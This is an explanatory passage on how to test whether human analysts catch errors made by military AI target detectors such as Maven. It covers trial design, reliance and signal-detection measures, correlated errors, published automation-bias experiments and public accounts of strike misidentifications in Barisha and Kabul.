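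The participants should be analysts trained on the kind of imagery in the test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice, and 20 of those experiments used novices. Someone who has never seen a missile launcher has little basis for rejecting the label "launcher", so a novice's mistakes may be a poor guide to an analyst's.

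No analyst should judge the same scene twice, because they may remember it. Testers can divide the scenes into two sets and have half the analysts judge the first set without the model and the second with it, while the other half do the reverse. They should also randomise which condition each analyst starts with, since people learn and tire during a trial. This design lets testers compare each analyst's work with and without the model. The true labels have to come from evidence that the analysts don't see.

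### Rarity, pressure and planted errors

The scenes need launchers and other vehicles, with a "launcher" box on some but not all of each. If every object had the same box, analysts could not use the boxes to tell launchers from other vehicles. Launchers without boxes are needed to test whether analysts with a detector stop searching the rest of the image.

Targets should be about as rare in the trial as they are in real use. If every second vehicle is a launcher, analysts may report launchers more readily than they would in a farming district, where launchers are rare. Errors planted in the model's labels create a similar problem, because an analyst who sees an absurd label every few minutes will start checking every label. Testers should plant few errors and not tell analysts how many to expect.

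The best errors to plant are ones the detector has made on archived images, since people easily reject an invented "launcher" label on an empty field. Some should have high scores, because an analyst may catch a fuel tanker labeled "launcher" at 0.55 but accept the same label at 0.95. To measure automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong, testers must also supply that evidence, such as an earlier photograph of the same tanker at a filling station. Without it, an analyst who accepts the label may simply have lacked information.

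The trial's pace and side tasks should match those of a real shift. Analysts with unlimited time will probably catch more errors than analysts with 72 seconds per recommendation, so testers should run the trial at both a normal and a busy pace.

The size of the trial depends on the rarest error that testers want to measure. Suppose analysts working without the model mistake 10 per cent of fuel tankers for launchers, and testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent when analysts use a model that makes the same mistake. Each arm of the trial then needs about 200 decisions on tankers that the model mislabels. If one scene in 100 contains such a tanker, each arm needs 20,000 scenes, or 400 hours of work at 72 seconds per scene. Planting these tankers so that they appear in five of every 100 scenes cuts this to 80 hours but makes the mix of scenes less realistic.

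The number of people who make those 200 decisions also matters, because one analyst's decisions resemble each other, just as frames from one video do. If the correlation between decisions by the same analyst is 0.1, having five analysts judge 40 tankers each provides about as much information as 41 independent decisions. Having 40 analysts judge five each provides about as much as 143. Comparing each analyst's aided work with their own unaided work recovers some of the lost information, but the results of a trial with five analysts still mostly describe those five people.

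### Accuracy, reliance and trust

To see what the model's advice changes, testers can have analysts answer first, then show them the model's label and let them revise. Suppose this produces 1,000 decisions:

| First answer | Model's advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 636 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 104 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 84 | 56 |
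| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| All | | 1,000 | 827 | 173 |

The analysts were right 800 times before they saw the advice, and the model was right 780 times. Together they were right 827 times, 2.7 percentage points above the higher of the two separate scores. If the analysts had always known when to believe the model, they would have been wrong only in the 60 cases where both were wrong, and would have scored 94 per cent.

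Over-reliance is the acceptance of wrong advice, and under-reliance is the rejection of right advice. Here the analysts ended with the wrong answer in 113 of the 220 cases where the advice was wrong (51 per cent), and in 60 of the 780 where it was right (8 per cent). The first figure overstates the harm, because in 57 of the 113 cases the analyst was already wrong. Two measures avoid this by counting only cases in which the analyst and the model first disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them that amount to:

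relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the table these are 84 / 140 (60 per cent) and 104 / 160 (65 per cent). The model's wrong answers led the analysts into 56 errors, and the analysts failed to accept 56 of the model's corrections. Telling them to trust the model less would probably prevent some of those errors but cause them to miss more corrections.

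Both measures require people to answer before they see the model's output, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. At a headquarters that uses Maven, however, the model's boxes are already on the map when the analyst looks. Answering first may also make people more careful. Testers should therefore run the main comparison in the order the real system uses and treat the answer-first version as a separate condition.

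Trust is a person's attitude to the model, whereas reliance is what they do with its output. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system little and still have to rely on it. Testers can ask analysts what share of the boxes they believe are right, then compare the answer with the share they accept and the share that are right. If an analyst believes 60 per cent of the boxes are right and accepts 90 per cent, but the detector's precision is 31 per cent, the analyst is overrating the detector and also approving boxes they doubt. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal the second problem.

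Testers should report decision times separately for right and wrong advice, including the slowest decisions. If analysts accept wrong advice as quickly as right advice, they probably aren't noticing anything odd. To measure workload, testers can ask analysts to rate their effort and give them a side task, such as answering messages. Slower replies suggest the main task leaves analysts less attention to spare.

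### Signal detection theory

An accuracy figure combines an analyst's ability to tell targets from other objects with their readiness to say "target". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each vehicle gives the analyst an impression of how much it resembles a launcher. Impressions from launchers vary around one average, and impressions from other vehicles vary around a lower average. The analyst says "target" when the impression exceeds a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written *d*′, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

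Testers calculate it from the hit rate *H*, the share of targets the analyst calls targets, and the false alarm rate *F*, which here means the share of other objects the analyst calls targets:

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *Z*(0.5) is 0 and *Z*(0.8) is 0.84. The criterion *c* measures bias. It is 0 for an analyst who leans neither way, and negative for one who says "target" readily. Suppose a trial gives these results:

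| | Hits | False alarms | *Z*(*H*) | *Z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Analyst with model | 90% | 35% | 1.28 | −0.39 | 1.67 | −0.45 |

*d*′ has hardly changed, so the analyst is no better at telling launchers from other vehicles, only readier to say "target". A briefing could still truthfully claim that the model raised the hit rate from 80 to 90 per cent. Among 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, the analyst would approve 9 more launchers and about 30 more of the other vehicles. The commander could have got much the same result without a model by telling the analyst to be less strict. If the hit rate had risen to 90 per cent with false alarms still at 20 per cent, *d*′ would have been 2.12.

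Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in a randomised experiment. AI recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time lowered people's thresholds without significantly changing *d*′ or accuracy. The 290 participants were members of the public judging word puzzles, so the result is a reason to measure *c* in a targeting trial but cannot be used to estimate the size of the shift there.

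A lower threshold can be right, because the best threshold depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is, according to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). In the earlier district, the detector marks 90 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of other vehicles, so a box multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 45, and the absence of one divides them by about 10. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that people therefore perform best with two thresholds, a lower one when the system gives an alert and a higher one when it doesn't. Testers should calculate hits and false alarms separately for marked and unmarked vehicles. An analyst who used the boxes well would lower the threshold for marked vehicles and raise it for unmarked ones, and *d*′ across all vehicles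 would rise.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to how people handle advice, treating it as a task of telling right advice from wrong. Among the 300 disagreements in the reliance table, the analysts accepted 60 per cent of the right advice and 35 per cent of the wrong advice, which gives a *d*′ of 0.64. They had almost no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice overall, but they were poor at telling whether it was right.

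A precise estimate of *d*′ requires a fair number of objects. With 100 targets and 100 other objects, an estimate of 1.68 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.1. The formula also fails if an analyst makes no false alarms, because *Z*(0) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses the common remedy of replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5 / *n*, where *n* is the number of trials. With this correction, an analyst with a hit rate of 80 per cent who approves none of 50 look-alikes has a *d*′ of 3.17, and one with the same hit rate who approves none of 500 has a *d*′ of 3.93. Part of that difference comes from the size of the test, so testers should publish the counts alongside *d*′.

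### Why two checks can share an error

A program that calculates the effect of human review by multiplying error rates may overstate it. An analyst who rejects 80 per cent of the district's 198 false detections would leave about 40. But testers may have measured that 80 per cent on ordinary vehicles, and these 198 looked enough like launchers to mislead the detector. If the same blur misleads the analyst, who then rejects only 30 per cent, 139 false detections remain. A second analyst would reduce the 40 to 8 if they also reject 80 per cent and their errors are independent of the first analyst's, but would reduce the 139 only to 97 if they also reject 30 per cent.

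Errors can coincide even more strongly between people. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses a collection in which 2,571 people labelled 10,000 images. Three people who labelled the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as if their errors had been independent. If each person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, that factor would raise the chance that all three are wrong from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 205. The factor was only 2.7 in a second collection, of film clips showing emotions, so a program can't rely on a figure from elsewhere and has to test its own analysts on the objects its detector got wrong.

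A person and a machine may complement each other better than two people do. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research in which people's decisions were more closely correlated with other people's than with machines'. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), an image classifier with 85 per cent accuracy gained more from being ideally paired with a person than with a second classifier, although the second classifier was more accurate than the person. The ideal pairing was assumed to pick the right answer whenever either partner had it, which real analysts can't do. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how strongly partners' errors can be correlated before a team can no longer outperform its members. For two partners who are each 80 per cent accurate, the limit is 0.8, though this depends on the assumptions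 of the paper's model.

Shared evidence can also make people too confident. Suppose a blurred shape gives an analyst odds of 4 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher, and the detector reaches the same odds from the same shape. An analyst who treats these as two independent findings multiplies them and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the detector used only what the analyst had already seen, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Kong and colleagues call this error correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, a more capable AI can make a person who does this less accurate when most of its evidence overlaps with theirs, because they count more evidence twice. Some distrust of the AI partly compensates for this, so testers shouldn't assume that teams do best when people trust the AI as much as its accuracy would justify.

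Kong and colleagues also propose a way to tell double-counting from distrust. Testers pair the same people with two AIs whose evidence overlaps with theirs to different degrees. People who account for the overlap give less weight to the AI that mostly repeats what they know, while people who neglect it give both the same weight. A military could compare a detector that uses the analyst's own photograph with one that uses radar. When Kong and colleagues tried the method on data from multiple-choice questions, it measured trust well but awareness of the overlap only weakly, because the overlap was small.

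### Interface choices to vary

Testers can use the same design to compare versions of the screen. They should either change one feature at a time or test every combination. Three features with two settings each would require eight versions to test every combination.

The screen could show no confidence score, the raw score, or the share of similar detections in the same area that proved correct. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, so a program shouldn't assume that displaying a number will help.

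**Order of image and label.** Analysts can see the machine's label at once or only after they record their own judgement. In a stricter version, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the machine judge each image separately, and a second person judges only the cases where they disagree. If all three are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the first person and the machine disagree in 32 per cent of cases, and the final answer is right in about 90 per cent. But no one reviews the cases where the first person and the machine agree on a wrong answer, and these are more common when the image has blur that affects both.

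Two reviewers may be more likely to make the same mistake if the second sees the first one's answer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* reports that forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. The teams may not have been random, but the result is a reason to test a version in which the first answer is hidden from the second reviewer.

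The software could force a second look by refusing an approval until the analyst has opened an earlier image or marked the feature that identifies the launcher. Raees and Papangelis classify such measures, known as cognitive forcing, as helpful in the experiments they reviewed. Testers should add a version that imposes the same delay without the extra task, since any benefit might come only from the delay. They should also check whether analysts begin to click through the step after a few days.

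A trial can also vary the analyst's role. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. In some versions the person approved the AI's classification of a road, and in others they chose between routes or could veto one. Changing only the person's role significantly changed the results, and enlarging the map greatly altered how some arrangements compared with others. The people were also simulated, using rules such as demanding more confidence from the AI after the vehicle hit a mine. The study can therefore suggest which roles are worth testing with real analysts, but it can't replace the trial.

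### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

The CDAO's human systems integration framework is the Pentagon's dedicated guidance on testing human-machine teams, though it isn't binding. For a detector, testers could use it to check whether analysts notice the vehicle and identify it correctly, and whether the staff then nominate the right target.

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests requires a program's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must examine how usable the system is, how often it performs its tasks correctly and how quickly it responds. They must also assess whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. Planting errors is an obvious way to test whether users recognise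 and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. It allows simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions, which would include most cases where a model is confidently wrong about a rare target.

These requirements allow a weak trial. The manual doesn't require an unaided arm, so a program could comply without learning whether the model improved anyone's decisions. Under the manual, testers evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" but not whether that confidence is justified. The manual also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, which is a measure of capacity, so a staff could score well by approving 1,000 targets an hour without looking at them.

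The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for developmental testers adds that a test strategy should cover the means to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. To include this in a team trial, testers could switch to snowy imagery partway through a session so that the detector begins to fail, then record how long the analysts take to notice and turn it off. They should also count how many wrong boxes the analysts approve in the meantime.

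## What experiments show about people checking machine identifications

People checking a machine's identifications tend to follow the machine most when they are least sure of their own answer. Researchers have found signs of this in members of the public, students and soldiers. They know much less about how often trained imagery analysts accept a detector's mistakes, because nearly all published experiments tested other people on simpler tasks.

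### Identifying aircraft with advice

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), was an online test of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

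Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds. Random advice would have contradicted them in about half the rounds, so they probably changed their answer in a little under half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them. They switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The drop to 16 per cent depends on few participants, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

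Switching answers also isn't always a mistake, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. During practice, with no time limit, participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to behave differently on this task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, it used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could still see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer.

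| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the better measure because it excludes rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. But it still includes people whose first answer was wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

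Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task, but adjusting for their practice scores did not remove the gap. They all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools had become far more familiar.

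The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The "tested" adviser gave wrong advice as often as the other one, so trusting it more did not help, although Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' confidence as well placed. Analysts at a headquarters could similarly trust a detector too much when it had passed its tests in a different climate.

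### Simulated drone strikes with random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied people who, unlike those in the easier aircraft rounds, could not check the advice against the picture. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

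| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Because the robot disagreed at random, it was right in only about 28 per cent of its disagreements in the laboratory and 35 per cent online, so participants would have done better to ignore it. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 66 for those who kept them.

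Giving the robot a physical body made no measurable difference in the laboratory. Online, people reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent when the disagreeing machine displayed its answer in a text box. A plain label on a targeting screen could be nearly as persuasive as a talking robot. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which offers some protection against mistaken strikes.

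These reversal rates are poor estimates of what analysts would do. Participants had no second image or other evidence to consult, so the experiment measured deference under uncertainty more than automation bias in the strict sense. They also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. The closest real equivalent may be an analyst who has one blurred image of a truck and cannot get another because the truck has since driven under trees.

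### Soldiers with recognition aids

Earlier research concerned aids that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. One type sends a signal from the rifle to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If no reply comes back, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use a simulated aid of this kind at different levels of reliability. The half who were told how reliable it was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others did.

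*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports an experiment with 36 active-duty American soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked towards each soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friend or enemy while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The recognition aid always drew a box around the figure. Two of its three versions also showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy, as either a filling bar or a row of ten dots.

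The estimate had little effect on the overall error rate, but it may have changed which errors the soldiers made. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that was wrong, for figures whose camouflage was purely friendly or purely enemy.

| Display | "Enemy", starting near | "Friendly", starting near | "Enemy", starting far | "Friendly", starting far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
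| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, soldiers were cautious about saying "enemy", so that answer was usually right. For figures that started 75 metres away, they lost this caution when the display included an estimate. With the dots, a third of the figures they called "enemy" were friendly soldiers. Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the aid more when the target was hard to see. That would be a bad time to trust it, because the simulated estimate was least accurate for distant figures.

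The evidence for this shift is weak. The plausible ranges, 6 to 34 per cent for the 18 per cent figure and 20 to 47 per cent for the 33 per cent figure, overlap considerably. The paper also gives a range for the bar's 39 per cent that does not include 39, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint. Still, the result is a good reason for testers to report wrong "enemy" answers separately at each distance, because the overall error rate alone would have made the display look harmless.

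### Rejecting correct advice

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students whether photographs of terrain at an American army base contained a camouflaged soldier. The students initially trusted an automated aid, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Maven's early users seem to have reacted similarly when they disconnected software that flickered or marked too much.

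*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. The researchers found algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust), especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. These experiments provide better evidence about military attitudes than an online sample of civilians could. But refusing a strike that could kill many bystanders may be correct even if the machine has identified the target correctly, because the law also limits the expected harm to civilians. High refusal rates therefore do not show how often people would reject a correct identification.

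Kahn and colleagues' numbers do not support their conclusion that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They report algorithm aversion in 44 per cent of the cadets' easier AI rounds and 45 per cent of the public's. The cadets had 516 such rounds, so the advice should have been right in about 258. Even if the cadets had been guessing, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 129 rounds, yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. The true rate of rejection must be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

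Analysts who ignored a detector completely would avoid its errors but still make all of their own, so the harm from rejecting good advice depends on how often people are wrong without it. The cadets misidentified 23 per cent of aircraft during practice, with no time limit. Gardony's soldiers misjudged 27 per cent of figures in the clearest camouflage, and even the XVIII Airborne Corps' analysts were wrong about 16 per cent of objects in the 2024 comparison with Maven.

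### When the pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combinations tended to fall short in tasks where people made decisions, and did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

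When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising wrong advice.

Maven scored well below the analysts in the 2024 comparison. If that gap remains, the pooled results give some reason to expect analysts with Maven to beat analysts alone. But if the detectors have since overtaken the analysts on some classes, human review might make those labels less accurate. A military might then ask reviewers to look for evidence the detector can't use, such as who owns the vehicle, instead of relabelling every tank.

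### Remedies and their measured effects

The most encouraging result with professionals comes from training, though on a different task. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, gave 32 intelligence analysts 30 minutes of training on recognising AI-generated pictures. Over 2,544 judgements, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the analysts correctly identified real images 14.2 points more often. If half the images were real, accuracy on the AI-generated ones improved by only about 4 points.

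A comparable course for targeting staff would show them the detector's own mistakes, such as fuel tankers labelled as launchers. Testers should then measure whether the staff reject more wrong labels without rejecting more correct ones. They should measure again some weeks later, because any improvement may fade.

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who knew why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. That is useful if people are rejecting good recommendations, but it could also lead them to accept more bad ones. Trials of explanations therefore need to include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations. Kahn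 and colleagues cite a review that found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, telling users how reliable an aid was helped, but the reliability figure has to apply to the conditions the user is in. Displaying the machine's uncertainty from moment to moment has less support, given Gardony's results and the review by Raees and Papangelis, which found no benefit from such displays.

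Software can easily hide the label until the analyst has answered, but participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all answered before they saw the advice, and many still changed right answers to wrong ones. The delay may have helped, since none of these experiments showed the advice first for comparison. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, because such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment where people planned healthy meals. They did not test these measures in their own drone task.

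A more accurate detector won't necessarily make people better at catching its errors. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a detector mislabels 20 of every 100 objects and analysts catch 60 per cent of those errors, so that 8 get through. If an update reduces the errors to 5 but analysts now catch only 20 per cent of them, 4 get through. That is fewer than before, but analysts catch only 1 error instead of 12. An estimate based on the old 60 per cent catch rate would put the number getting through at only 2.

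### A targeter's account and the pace of review

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's rare account of an Army artillery targeter doing this work. He was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the system had flagged them.

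His experience fits the experiments on over-reliance, but accepting several recommendations in a row isn't necessarily a sign of over-reliance. If 80 per cent of recommendations were right, a reviewer who judged each one perfectly would accept three in a row about half the time. If only 31 per cent were right, as in the earlier district with few launchers, that would happen only 3 per cent of the time. The account doesn't include the share of recommendations that were right, or what the targeter checked before clicking. It is good evidence that at least one trained user approved targets without understanding the system's reasons, which is a behaviour testers can look for. It doesn't show how common the behaviour is or how many errors it let through.

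Reports on the pace of targeting are also hard to interpret. GZERO Media, summarising Manson, says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. War on the Rocks gives the same two numbers, but its 1,000 is the number of targets that Central Command generated and prioritised in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, when the system already included Claude. The two reports therefore disagree about what the increase measures. Neither number is a count of strikes, which averaged about 340 a day (13,000 in 38 days).

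If 20 people were on duty around the clock and shared the review equally, they would have about 29 minutes for each target at 1,000 targets a day and just under 6 minutes at 5,000. Six minutes could be enough to compare an earlier image, whereas the claimed rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour would leave 72 seconds for each. But targets probably arrive in bursts, and the same people have other duties. GZERO Media reports Manson's concern that the ability to verify targets is eroding, which seems likely at 5,000 targets a day unless the military adds reviewers. To confirm it, investigators would need logs of how long reviewers spent on each target, which images they opened and which approvals later proved wrong.

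### From students and volunteers to trained crews

Very few studies involve people whose job is to interpret military images. In Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, four Brazilian Air Force image analysts answered ten questions about electronic targets with the help of a manual. They scored 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes on average. A language model with access to the manual also scored 8 and took 7.1 minutes. The analysts then wrote a target report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7. None of them worked with the model, so the pilot doesn't show whether they would notice its mistakes. Dantas and colleagues plan to test that next, and note that very few people have the necessary training.

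Trained crews may resist bad advice better than volunteers do, and the cadets' results are consistent with this. Experience may also help people tell good systems from bad ones. When one part of a system is unreliable, people can lose trust in all of it, but PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* reports that experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones in a group from the unreliable ones. Analysts whose map combines several suppliers' detectors would need the same skill, but they could use it only if the map showed which detector drew each box.

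Other differences could make real crews do worse. The volunteers judged 10 aircraft or 12 drone targets, whereas an analyst working at 72 seconds per recommendation would judge 400 in an eight-hour shift. Short experiments can't measure how fatigue or months of mostly correct labels affect an analyst's attention. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, which gave the volunteers far more practice in catching mistakes than they would get from a detector that is wrong once in 50 labels.

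The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be used to estimate how many wrong targets a headquarters would approve. The finding that people rely more on the machine when they are unsure is more likely to apply there, since it appeared with different people and tasks, though the evidence from soldiers is thin. It suggests that human review will be weakest in haze, at long range and on unfamiliar vehicles, where detectors also tend to make more mistakes.

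Militaries could get a first estimate for their own analysts with fairly little effort. The cadets completed their survey in a median of 12 minutes. A similar test for analysts could use more images and replace the aircraft with archived drone footage and the random advice with the detector's real labels.

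## Identification errors in real operations

Public accounts of real strikes are a poor basis for estimating error rates. Researchers running an experiment know which aircraft belongs to the enemy because they chose it, but after a strike, investigators have to work out what the target was from video, wreckage and witnesses. The military holds most of this evidence and often releases little of it. Public accounts are more useful for finding out where an identification went wrong. This matters to testers because some errors, such as those caused by an out-of-date database, can't be fixed with a better detector.

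An identification can fail at five points. The examples below again use the tank at the edge of the wood.

| Point of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image lacks the necessary detail | Netting hides the features that distinguish a tank from an excavator |
| Label | The image is good enough, but a model or an analyst names the object wrongly | A clearly visible excavator gets the label "tank" |
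| Database | A stored record is wrong, old or cut off from newer information | The file still lists a tank depot that has become a bus garage |
| Human judgement | People draw the wrong conclusion from a correct label | Analysts take villagers near a wrecked tank for its crew |
| Target rules | The rules permit an attack on weak evidence | Crews may attack any vehicle that approaches the wood |

A single strike can involve several of these failures.

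### Barisha, Syria, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three men were driving home about 300 metres away. Helicopters attacked their vehicle and killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

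Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), most surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

The dispute is about who the men were. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers who had just finished work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

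If Manson's account is right, the detector was correct. A model test would score the vehicle as a true positive, and as one that people had missed. But the detection was no evidence that the men were lawful targets, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of fighters after the box = odds before × *P*(box | fighters) / *P*(box | civilians)

A vehicle detector finds a van equally well whoever is inside, so a detection doesn't change the probability that the van is carrying fighters. If 1 in 20 vehicles on that road at night carried fighters, the chance that this one did was 5 per cent both before and after the detection. Any stronger belief had to come from something else, such as the van's direction, its reaction to the helicopters or other intelligence.

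The commander may have had such information. If the men were labourers, the failure was most likely in human judgement or the target rules for the raid, but the public evidence doesn't show which. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which overstates the role of AI, because a person ordered it and the helicopter crews might have noticed the van anyway.

The detection could still have made the attack more likely by drawing the commander's attention to the van. Suppose people notice 50 of every 100 civilian vehicles near raids without a detector and 90 with one, and they wrongly attack 2 per cent of those they notice. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 1 to 1.8, even though people's judgement is no worse and the detector mislabels nothing. The extra detections could also save a raiding party from an ambush, so a test should count both effects.

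### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, attributes the strike to a misidentification. According to public accounts, people watching drone video made the mistake. They had intelligence that Islamic State was planning an attack with a white Toyota, and they followed one for about eight hours. The driver worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching thought he was loading explosives, but the containers probably held water.

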